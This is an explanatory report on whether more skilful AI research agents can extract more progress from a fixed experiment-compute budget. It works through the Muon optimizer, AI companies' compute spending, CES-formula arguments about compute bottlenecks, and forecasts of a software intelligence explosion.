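# Whether Smarter Research Agents Can Extract More Progress from Fixed Experiment Compute

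## How AI research spends its experiment compute

A modern AI model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which developers set by training the model. During training, the model makes predictions about data such as text, software measures how wrong they are (the loss), and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. These steps repeat many times, and the whole process is called a training run. A training run needs specialized chips, and the amount of calculation they do is called compute. Compute is often measured in H100 hours, where one H100 hour is an hour of work by one Nvidia H100 data-center chip.

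Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method or data mix will produce a better model, so they have to test it, usually with more training runs. Experiment compute is the computing power used for these tests, as opposed to the final training of a product model or answering users. AI companies now have research agents, which are AI systems that plan, run and interpret experiments with little human help. Forecasts of AI progress depend in part on whether smarter agents would make more progress with the same chips or just run short of chips sooner.

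### One idea, from first test to product model

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic labs how they work. Their answers fit a loop in which researchers form a hypothesis, run an experiment and use the result to form the next hypothesis. They said that thinking of an idea and planning the test is fairly quick, while writing and debugging the code takes much longer.

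The optimizer Muon is a convenient example to follow through this loop because much of its history is public. AdamW, the usual optimizer, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon instead treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and evens out the update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. The hypothesis was that this would make models learn faster.

According to the blogger varunneal, Muon came out of the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as little time as possible. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the method improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. A speedrun attempt can serve as a proxy run, a small experiment that researchers use to predict the result of a larger one. A copy of the contest's readme on Trendshift's *AI prompts* page gives a time of 3 minutes on eight H100s (0.4 H100 hours),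 down from 45 minutes at the start. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, assumes a cloud price of $1.50 to $3 per H100 hour for 2024, so one attempt costs about a dollar.

One good result at this scale is weak evidence that an idea works. Training starts from random parameter values, and repeating an experiment with a different random start, or seed, gives a slightly different final loss. This variation is called seed noise. Suppose that repeat runs have a standard deviation of 0.003, and that a new idea lowers the average loss by 0.004. The difference between one run with the idea and one without it then has a random error of about 0.0042 (0.003 times the square root of 2), which is larger than the effect. With nine runs on each side, the error falls to 0.0014, well below the effect. Those eighteen runs use about 7 H100 hours in total at speedrun scale. If each run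 took 100,000 H100 hours, the same check would take 1.8 million.

Muon has also been tested on larger models. Jordan and colleagues list a Muon run that matched GPT-2 XL, a well-known model from 2019, for $175 of compute, or roughly 60 to 120 H100 hours at Epoch's prices. Stronger confirmation came from Moonlight, a larger model from the Chinese lab behind the Kimi systems. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonlight's developers got Muon to work at that size by adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, and by adjusting the size of the updates for different parts of the network. Moonlight has 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, and it trained on 5.7 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 10²³ operations. If the chips reached 15 to 35% of their peak speed, the run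 took between 80,000 and 190,000 H100 hours and cost very roughly $120,000 to $580,000.

The Muon optimizer has carried over from small experiments to large models. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites a 2025 result that Muon is twice as compute-efficient as AdamW, and it has been used to train Kimi K2, GLM 4.5 and, according to *MeqMuon* (2026), DeepSeek-V4. However, each Muon step takes more computation than an AdamW step, and *Gram Newton-Schulz* shows that the extra computation grows quickly with model size. A gain measured in training steps on a small model can therefore overstate the time saved on a large one.

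The last stage is the final training run of a product. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At the low end of both ranges, the run would have taken 86 million H100 hours. That is about 200 million times the compute of a speedrun attempt, so a company could test almost no ideas at that size.

### How companies divide their compute

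The best public breakdown for a leading company is still Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. It relies on press reports of documents that investors saw in September of that year, so the last quarter is a projection. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users), and $1 billion for research compute. The accounts spread the research figure over "multiple years", and Epoch took it to mean $2 billion of actual use in 2024. That brings research and development (R&D) to about $5 billion. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models made up 9.6% of that. Final training therefore took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending, serving users took 26%, and the rest of R&D took the remaining two thirds.

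That remainder includes more than experiments in the strict sense, since it also covers generating synthetic training data and training models that OpenAI never released. It also overstates how much computation researchers got for the money, because, as Denain and Wu point out, failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs leave research chips idle more often than chips in a final training run.

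The pattern holds for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their compute costs when they listed on the stock exchange. The table compares their costs with Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic, which come from press reports and are less certain, and with leaked OpenAI accounts for 2025.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving users | R&D share of the two | Final runs as share of R&D compute |
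|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% | no estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | no estimate |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

For MiniMax and Z.ai the last column covers the full year up to the same end date.

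The R&D share in the OpenAI row for 2025 is uncertain and could be anywhere from half to two thirds. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At published the leaked payments in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter confirmed the accounts to the Financial Times. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) splits OpenAI's 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. The leaked payments cover one supplier and follow accounting categories, which may not match how the chips were used. At either end of the range, the R&D share fell from 2024 while the amount of money rose.

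Compute budgets have since grown again. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to the research firm Sacra's *Anthropic* profile. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Neither figure is broken down into spending on experiments and spending on serving users.

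A newer use of compute is running coding agents for researchers. OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This compute goes into planning and writing experiments rather than running them, so it does not count as experiment compute, though it may well compete for the same hardware.

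### More rounds or more experiments per round

A thousand H100 hours can be serial compute, parallel compute, or a mix of the two. With serial compute, one chip runs for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and completes a hundred ten-hour experiments one after another, so the researcher can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. With parallel compute, a hundred chips run all hundred experiments at once in ten hours, but the researcher must choose them all before seeing any results. Ten chips running for a hundred hours would allow ten rounds of ten experiments.

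*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI systems and human experts design experiments. Each participant gets 40 hours of chip time on one H100 and can run only one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn define twice the efficiency as reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. They warn that this doesn't necessarily mean half the hardware would be enough, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

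Buying more chips mostly lets a company run more experiments in parallel in each round. A ten-hour experiment still takes ten hours unless the work splits well across chips. Good judgment should matter most when there are many rounds, because researchers can use the results of each round to choose the next experiments, whereas with a single round they have to choose every experiment in advance.

### Four factors in the yield of an experiment budget

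The progress from a fixed budget depends on four things: how many experiments the compute pays for, what share of them run correctly, what share of those test a good idea, and what share of the resulting gains survive at large scale. If C is the budget, c the compute per experiment, and v, g and s the three shares in that order, then

lasting gains = (C ÷ c) × v × g × s.

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 H100 hours and runs 100 experiments of 10 hours each. Faults spoil 20% of them, leaving 80. Of those, 5% test good ideas, which produces 4 gains, and half of these survive at large scale, leaving 2 lasting gains. A second lab has the same budget but needs only 4 hours per experiment, so it runs 250. Faults spoil 5% of them, 8% of the rest test good ideas, and 60% of the resulting gains survive at large scale, leaving 11.4 lasting gains.

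The second lab gets 2.5 times as many experiments, 1.19 times the share that run correctly, 1.6 times the share of good ideas and 1.2 times the survival rate. None of these advantages is dramatic alone, but multiplied together they give a 5.7-fold advantage. This can also be expressed as a compute multiplier, which is the compute a reference researcher needs to reach a result divided by the compute another researcher needs to reach it. The first lab needs 1,000 hours to reach 2 lasting gains and the second would need about 175, so the second lab's compute multiplier is also 5.7.

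Multiplying the factors overstates the second lab's progress because they are not independent. The easiest way to reduce the compute per experiment is to make experiments smaller or shorter, and results from smaller experiments may carry over to large models less often. If only 10.5% of the second lab's gains carried over, it would be back at 2. Low-compute experiments also lose their advantage if seed noise forces the lab to repeat each one several times.

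Confirming results also takes compute, which the example leaves out. Suppose each promising result needs a 50-hour follow-up run. The first lab has 4 results to confirm and uses 1,200 hours in total, while the second has 19 and uses 1,950. The second lab's lead per hour of compute then shrinks from a factor of 5.7 to a factor of 3.5.

The formula has two other gaps that are harder to quantify. It counts gains without accounting for their size, although one advance like Muon may be worth dozens of small adjustments. It also leaves out good ideas that fail the small test and so never get a large one. One of Owen's interviewees described training methods that had never worked on small models but now work at very large scale, and a lab that relies on proxy runs would have discarded them.

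### Which part of this is skill

Experiment skill is how well a researcher chooses, designs, stops and interprets experiments on a given problem. It is easy to confuse with two related abilities.

The first is coding. A fast, careful programmer loses fewer runs to bugs and gets more work out of each chip, and so makes more progress with the same compute even without better ideas about what to test. In practice, it is hard to separate coding skill from the quality of the ideas, because a disappointing result may come from a bad idea or from a bug. Another of Owen's interviewees asked whether anyone would be willing to conclude from an agent's failed attempt that the method itself doesn't work. Jaffe and Sherburn address this by having the same AI coder write and run the code for everyone, while the person or model under test only describes experiments in words and reads the reports. This keeps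 coding skill roughly constant, so differences in score come mainly from how well each participant chooses and interprets experiments.

Choosing a problem is also a separate skill, since a researcher could be excellent at getting results from 40 H100 hours and still spend a year on a problem that doesn't matter. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but they give every participant the problem, so their test covers only the experimental part. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing problem choice. Models chose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research, with no experiments to run, and the model Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people.

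With coding and problem choice set aside, the dispute about smarter researchers and fixed compute is over whether experiment skill raises the yield of a fixed budget and, if it does, whether the gain has a ceiling. The formula implies one very loose ceiling, since three of its factors are shares and cannot exceed 100%. The first lab could never get more than 100 lasting gains from its 100 experiments, which is fifty times what it gets now. Any further improvement would have to come from experiments that each use less compute. Researchers run experiments because they cannot foresee which ideas are good, so the practical limit must be a good deal lower.

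## The view that compute sets the pace of research

Researchers need experiments to find out which ideas work, so some forecasters conclude that smarter research agents would soon reach the limit of what a fixed amount of compute allows. Much of this argument is part of a debate about the software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware.

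Tom Davidson, who thinks such a loop is plausible, set out the opposing case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His imagined skeptic begins, "ML is empirical. You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." The skeptic allows that researchers can waste less compute, but says that once they have designed their experiments well, another million agents writing code won't help, because there are no spare chips to run it on. On this view, progress would then slow, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each new one takes more experiments than the last, while the number of experiments per month stays fixed.

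Erdil and Barnett argue for a version of this view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They treat thinking and experimental data as complementary inputs to research, so a lot of one is worth little without more of the other. Their main evidence is that, of the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each at about 3 to 4 times a year. They concede that this match can't show how strongly the two inputs depend on each other. AI companies were also hiring quickly. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill give a growth rate for OpenAI's staff after late 2022 that works out to 2.3 times a year, against 3.7 times for its compute.

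Erdil and Barnett also point out that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without any explosion of progress. They wrote this in early 2025, when research agents could do far less than they can now.

### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe complementary inputs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. Davidson applies it to AI research:

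Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute, L is research labor (human or AI) and Y is the speed of progress. All three equal 1 today, so Y = 3 means three times today's speed. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labor. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually report as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is below 0, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

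To see what happens when a company adds researchers but no chips, set K = 1:

Y = [α + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With ρ = −0.4, L^ρ equals 1/L^0.4, which shrinks as L grows. It is 0.40 with ten times the labor, 0.16 with a hundred times and 0.004 with a million times. As L grows without limit, the labor term approaches zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). If α is 0.5, that limit is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, so even unlimited researchers could make progress at most about 5.7 times as fast as today. The table gives the speed of progress for other values of ρ, with α = 0.5.

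| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

With ten times the labor, ρ makes fairly little difference. With a thousand times the labor, the speed-up ranges from 2 to 32 depending on ρ, and beyond that the rows differ even more. The disagreement over ρ therefore matters mainly for very large numbers of AI researchers.

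The ceiling also depends heavily on α, which Davidson considers less important. In a competitive market, α would equal compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that share at 59 to 75% and use about two thirds. With α at two thirds, the ceiling drops from 5.7 to 2.8 for ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 for ρ = −0.2.

Whether a smarter researcher faces the same ceiling depends on how skill enters the formula. If a brilliant researcher counts as several ordinary ones, skill increases L and the ceiling stays the same. If the researcher gets m times as much out of every H100 hour, skill multiplies K by m and the ceiling rises m-fold. The skeptic's conclusion follows only if skill increases L alone, or if m has a low limit.

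### A number from American factories

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used an estimate of the elasticity between capital and labor in US manufacturing. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) puts that elasticity at about 0.7, so if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital, factories end up with about 7% more capital per worker. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4. Erdil and Barnett write that complementarity of this strength would stop a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. They don't show the calculation, and the 5.7-fold ceiling is Davidson's attempt to reconstruct it.

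The published version of the study, Oberfield and Raval (2021), has lower estimates. They used census data on more than 180,000 plants at a time and compared plants in the same industry in high-wage and low-wage areas. Individual plants had elasticities of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The elasticity for the whole sector is higher, because plants with more machinery gain market share when wages rise, but it fell from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007. An elasticity of 0.54 gives a ρ of −0.85 and a ceiling of only 2.3. If factories were a good guide, compute would hold research back even more than Erdil and Barnett suggested.

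Davidson has several reasons to doubt that these estimates are a good guide. One is that most such estimates cover short time spans, while over longer periods companies invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. He adds that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks. The objection is only partly right about Oberfield and Raval's study. Local wage differences last for decades, so the study already captures how plants respond to a permanent change in wages, but it holds the available technology fixed. When Oberfield and Raval allow wages to influence which technologies people invent, the elasticity rises from their estimate toward 1 but doesn't pass it. In the CES formula, that raises the ceiling, which disappears only if the elasticity reaches 1.

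Extrapolation is a more serious problem. According to Davidson, the ratio of labor to capital typically varies by a factor of about two in studies of this kind, whereas a software intelligence explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI and Davidson put Oberfield and Raval's number into a formula and extrapolated to infinity, but Oberfield and Raval do not offer it for that purpose. They define the aggregate elasticity as the response to a small change in prices and explicitly avoid assuming any formula for the sector as a whole.

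Davidson also objects that the factory data reflect changes in the number of workers, while AI progress would also bring smarter and faster ones. The study's method supports his objection, because Oberfield and Raval adjust local wages for education and experience so that differences in skill don't distort the comparison. Their elasticity therefore doesn't measure the effect of better workers, which is the main question about research agents. Factories also have no obvious equivalent of a proxy run.

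### Only the largest experiments count

Davidson's most direct argument against the ceiling is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability, so researchers can run more experiments without more hardware.

Skeptics can answer that small experiments don't settle what works in the largest models. On this view, progress depends on frontier-scale runs, which are experiments close in size to the largest models being trained. If such a run takes 1% of a lab's compute, the lab can run at most 100 of them, however good its algorithms are.

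Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give this claim a formula:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

E is the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run. If it spends as much compute on research as on training its main models, it can run one full-size experiment. The factor x accounts for extrapolation from smaller runs. If researchers can reliably predict full-size results from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and the company gets the equivalent of 1,000 full-size experiments. Better algorithms don't change the ratio of research compute to training compute because they make both more productive by the same factor. This assumes that the company uses its efficiency gains to train more capable models. If it kept the capability of its main models fixed for a while, it could run more experiments at that level.

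Some evidence suggests that scale matters in this way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on software ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." It also suggests that training on human feedback and training models to reason at length would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Erdil (2025) goes further in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, arguing that most important software innovations are useless at small scales. Muon is a counterexample, since its developers found it in a contest with tiny models and it later worked in some very large ones.

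Davidson replies that researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs. He also argues that the claim doesn't fit the past ten years, when the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, leaving enough compute for fewer and fewer frontier-scale runs. If these runs were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and he thinks it didn't.

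One weakness of the historical reply is that it counts runs for the whole world, although a company learns mostly from its own. Spending estimates by Denain and Wu allow a rough count per company. In 2024, OpenAI's research and development compute outside final training runs cost about 9.4 times as much as the final runs. If a frontier-scale run costs 1% of the total cost of those final runs, OpenAI could have paid for about 940 in a year. The same calculation gives about 710 for Z.ai and 340 for MiniMax. Not all of that money paid for experiments, so the real numbers were lower, but runs of this size were hardly scarce, although OpenAI could have afforded only about nine full-size runs. No comparable figures exist for earlier years, so it isn't clear whether the number per company has fallen.

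Progress could have been steady even if frontier-scale runs were scarce, because the number of researchers grew at the same time. In the CES formula with ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, where K is the number of frontier-scale runs, halving K while research labor grows tenfold still makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. Davidson's history is therefore evidence against the extreme claim that these runs alone set the pace, but it is compatible with a ceiling that researchers have not yet reached.

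It's also uncertain whether progress held steady. In its 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold per year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times. A range that wide could easily hide a slowdown. Some innovations also save proportionally more compute in larger models, so part of the measured progress may come from using them in ever larger training runs. A company with fixed compute would lose that part. But Epoch AI also observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year with little growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

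Davidson's point about extrapolation is the better of his two replies. Whitfill and Wu write that the value of x doesn't affect their conclusions as long as it is constant, for example because AI systems are no better than people at extrapolating. But extrapolating well is part of experiment skill. If a better researcher can rely on runs a thousandth of full size where others need a hundredth, x rises from 100 to 1,000 and the same chips can run ten times as many useful experiments. The number of frontier-scale experiments is fixed only if researchers don't get better at extrapolating.

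### How much of the position holds up

The basic argument still holds, because some experiments are unavoidable as long as researchers cannot predict every result. Adding researchers without adding chips therefore brings diminishing returns. Even Davidson considers a hard compute bottleneck plausible. The bottleneck gets worse as problems get harder, so a lab that reached the maximum speedup over today's pace might not be able to sustain it.

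The specific ceilings are much less certain. A ceiling of 5.7 depends on a ρ taken from factories and an α of 0.5. Davidson chose that α as a rough estimate, reasoning that labs clearly want both more researchers and more compute, so neither is a hard bottleneck today. Data from AI companies haven't settled the matter, since Whitfill and Wu find that compute and labor are substitutes when they count raw compute but complements when they count frontier-scale runs. Economists still considered the question open in the fall of 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute as a bottleneck only if it proves to be a strong complement to model capabilities, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves a full account of compute's roles in research to future work.

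Davidson's preferred range for ρ, between −0.2 and 0, is no better supported by measurements. He chose it because he finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, given everything that abundant researchers could do to shrink, redesign and cut short experiments. He acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low maximum. He also thinks the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little until AI labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But with a thousand times the labor, the formula gives a speed-up of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if ρ is 0.

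The forecasts differ less than the arguments do. Erdil calls his arguments "not very strong" and gives about a 10% chance that, for at least a few consecutive months in the next decade, algorithmic progress will be ten times faster while the stock of compute no more than doubles. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance of a more extreme outcome, a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by software efficiency) within a year on the same hardware. Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter gives about a 15% chance of that much software progress in a year.

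## The view that skill multiplies the value of compute

Extrapolating from smaller runs is only one way a better researcher could get more out of a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Daniel Eth list several others in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With abundant AI researchers, a lab could check every experiment for bugs and design flaws before it starts, watch it as it runs, and end it once the important results are in. It could also study each result in more depth and compare it with everything else the lab has learned. On this view compute matters a great deal, but its value depends on the skill of the researchers using it.

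### Savings on each experiment

A lab can save compute by ending failing runs early. Suppose a lab runs 100 experiments of 10 H100 hours each, and 80 of them are clearly failing after 3 hours. If the lab lets them all finish, it uses 1,000 H100 hours. If it stops the 80 failures at hour 3, it uses 440, which is a compute multiplier of about 2.3. The real saving would be smaller if some of the slow starters would have eventually succeeded, because the lab would then be discarding good ideas too.

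Better-designed comparisons also save compute. Suppose a lab wants to test three changes to its training method, with eight runs on each side of every comparison to average out seed noise. Three separate tests take 48 runs. If the lab instead runs each of the eight possible combinations of the changes twice, it needs only 16 runs, and each change is still on in eight runs and off in the other eight. The lab learns about as much with a third of the compute, as long as the changes don't interfere with one another.

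*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) roughly estimates such savings. It considers an AI system that codes as well as the best human engineers, but much faster and in many copies, and then one that also matches the best human researchers. The table shows its estimates of how much each factor would speed up software progress.

| Factor | AI matches the best coders | Further gain if AI also matches the best researchers |
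|---|---|---|
| Moving compute to the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Fewer bugs and earlier stopping | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| More elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Better research taste from more thought | not counted | 2 to 8 |
| Better research taste from greater ability | not counted | 1.5 to 5 |
| Blind spots that identical copies share | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |

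The first row needs some explanation. If a lab today gave its best team all of its compute instead of a fifth, Kokotajlo and Lifland think the team would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With nearly instant coding, they think the team might go five times as fast.

The factors for the AI coder multiply to 5.8. Those for the AI researcher, including a factor of 5 for its coding, multiply to 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. They settled on 25 because two other methods gave 26 and 24. Both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, so their agreement is weaker evidence for 25 than it seems.

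A survey they cite has a similar problem. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster progress would be with 30 AI copies of each colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their direct answers averaged about 5 times, but their estimates for the separate factors multiplied to about 14 times. One likely reason is that the savings overlap. For example, if someone catches a bug before a run starts, early stopping can't also save the compute that the bug would have wasted. A list of plausible savings is therefore good evidence that skill multiplies the value of compute, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

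### The strongest-link argument

When ρ is negative, the CES formula treats research as a chain limited by its weakest link. In his Forethought note, Davidson instead proposes a "strongest link" view, where several routes lead to better AI and only one has to stay open. Researchers might extrapolate from small runs, design better experiments, improve scaffolding (the software around a finished model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks), or build a data flywheel, in which each model helps produce training data for the next. Each route has its own ρ, and researchers would move to whichever makes the best use of abundant labor.

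Suppose that a lab's main line of research has a ρ of −0.4, and that a second line has a ρ of −0.1 but yields only a fifth as much progress today. With ten times the labor, the main line runs at 2.4 times its present speed, and the second line reaches 0.6 on the same scale. With a thousand times the labor, the main line still leads by 4.9 to 3.5. With a million times, the main line has nearly leveled off at 5.6, while the second has reached 22. Measuring ρ on the lab's current work would not reveal that the second line eventually overtakes the main one.

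Davidson and Eth suggest fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting as ways to make progress with little compute. They also raise the possibility of replacing machine learning with systems that AI researchers design explicitly, which would need no training.

The argument works only if the routes can substitute for each other. Better scaffolding may stop helping until the model inside it improves, and if improving the model takes large training runs, progress through scaffolding still depends on those runs. The low-compute routes also use compute, since producing training data and testing scaffolds both require running finished models many times, often on the same chips. Davidson and Eth also concede in their Forethought report that working around a shortage of compute may slow progress.

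Davidson's note describes an extreme case in which unlimited AI researchers replace an experiment entirely by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He accepts that this isn't feasible. The case also shows a weakness in treating labor and compute as separate inputs, since AI researchers run on chips too and would use far more computation this way than the experiment would.

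### Better algorithms as a source of experiments

Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Davidson and Eth estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. At that rate, a lab with a fixed set of chips could train 16 times as many models of a given ability after two years. In the CES formula, an S-fold gain in efficiency turns K into SK, so the ceiling rises S-fold.

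Skeptics who think only frontier-scale runs count would not accept this. Davidson and Eth raise a separate problem, which is that the record of fast software progress comes from years when hardware was also growing. Each jump in scale may have opened up easy improvements that nobody had looked for, and fixed hardware would rule out further jumps.

Davidson and Eth express the effect as r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research, each doubling takes less time than the last when r is above 1 and more time when it is below 1. They put r at roughly 1 to 4 from historical data, but lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. Because that range includes values below 1, even these two advocates of the loop leave open whether fixed compute would stop it. Progress could still be fast for a while with r below 1. In their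 example with an r of 0.7, where the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer, software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast has since given way to a formal model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which skill has a term of its own:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

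Experiment throughput is roughly how many experiments a lab runs. The model calculates it from coding labor and experiment compute, using a CES formula with a central ρ of about −0.16. Research taste is the value a lab gets from each experiment. It includes choosing research directions, so it is broader than experiment skill. The model sets taste at 1 for the median researcher at a leading company and at 3.7 for someone better than 99.9% of colleagues.

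Faster coding raises only throughput, which has a limit. The model's 90% range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201, so its developers are very unsure where that limit is. Taste multiplies throughput, so better taste raises the limit too.

The model can then answer a question that matters for fixed compute, which is whether improvements in taste alone could make progress faster and faster. Let S be software efficiency, T taste and X throughput. The growth rate of S is proportional to

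T × X ÷ S^β

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. Better software produces AI systems with better taste, so suppose that T grows as S^m. With X held constant, the growth rate is then proportional to S^(m − β). It rises over time if m is larger than β and falls if m is smaller.

In 38% of the simulations that the AI Futures Project ran with Lifland's settings, m was large enough for taste alone to make progress accelerate. In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up took 20% longer than the one before. The central estimate from the most detailed model built on this view is therefore that better taste cannot sustain an acceleration without more compute or better coding. However, the model leaves out any shift toward research that needs less compute, which Lifland thinks might speed up progress.

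The value of m is the weak point, because nobody had measured how fast AI research taste improves. The model's developers inferred it from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures. They have since changed both the model and their forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accounted for a lab's need to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast progress less likely. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) kept the forecasting model unchanged but brought their forecasts forward, after concluding that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They now expect AI systems that can replace the best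 human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. But the factor of 1.7 covers everything AI does for research, including faster coding, so it isn't evidence about taste in particular.

The importance of taste also depends on whether compute grows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, leaves superhuman taste out of its forecast *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) and assumes that compute keeps growing at current rates. In most of the simulations, AI software still becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035. Superhuman taste may therefore mostly affect how soon very powerful AI arrives if compute keeps growing, but a lab with fixed compute would have to rely on it much more.

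### Where skill enters the formula

The disagreement between the two views comes down to where T goes in the CES formula. If it multiplies compute, the formula becomes

Y = [α(TK)^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With K = 1 and unlimited labor, the labor term drops out as before, which leaves

Y = [αT^ρ]^(1/ρ) = T × α^(1/ρ)

The old ceiling was α^(1/ρ), so skill multiplies it by T. With ρ = −0.4, α = 0.5 and T = 2.3, the multiplier from the early-stopping example, the ceiling rises from 5.7 to 13.

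If T multiplies labor instead, the formula is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)(TL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As L grows, (TL)^ρ shrinks to zero whatever T is, so the ceiling stays at 5.7. In the AI Futures Model, T instead multiplies the output of the whole formula, which has the same effect as multiplying both compute and labor by T. The table gives the speed of progress in each case for T = 2.3 and fixed compute.

| Effect of skill | Today's labor | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
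|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra skill | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Multiplies labor | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Multiplies compute | 1.5 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 13 |
| Multiplies total output | 2.3 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 13 |

With today's labor, progress is 1.5 times as fast whether skill multiplies labor or compute. With a thousand times the labor, progress is twice as fast if skill multiplies compute. So a lab could see its best researchers outperform the rest for years without learning which view is right. To find out, it would have to test directly how much compute different researchers need to reach the same result.

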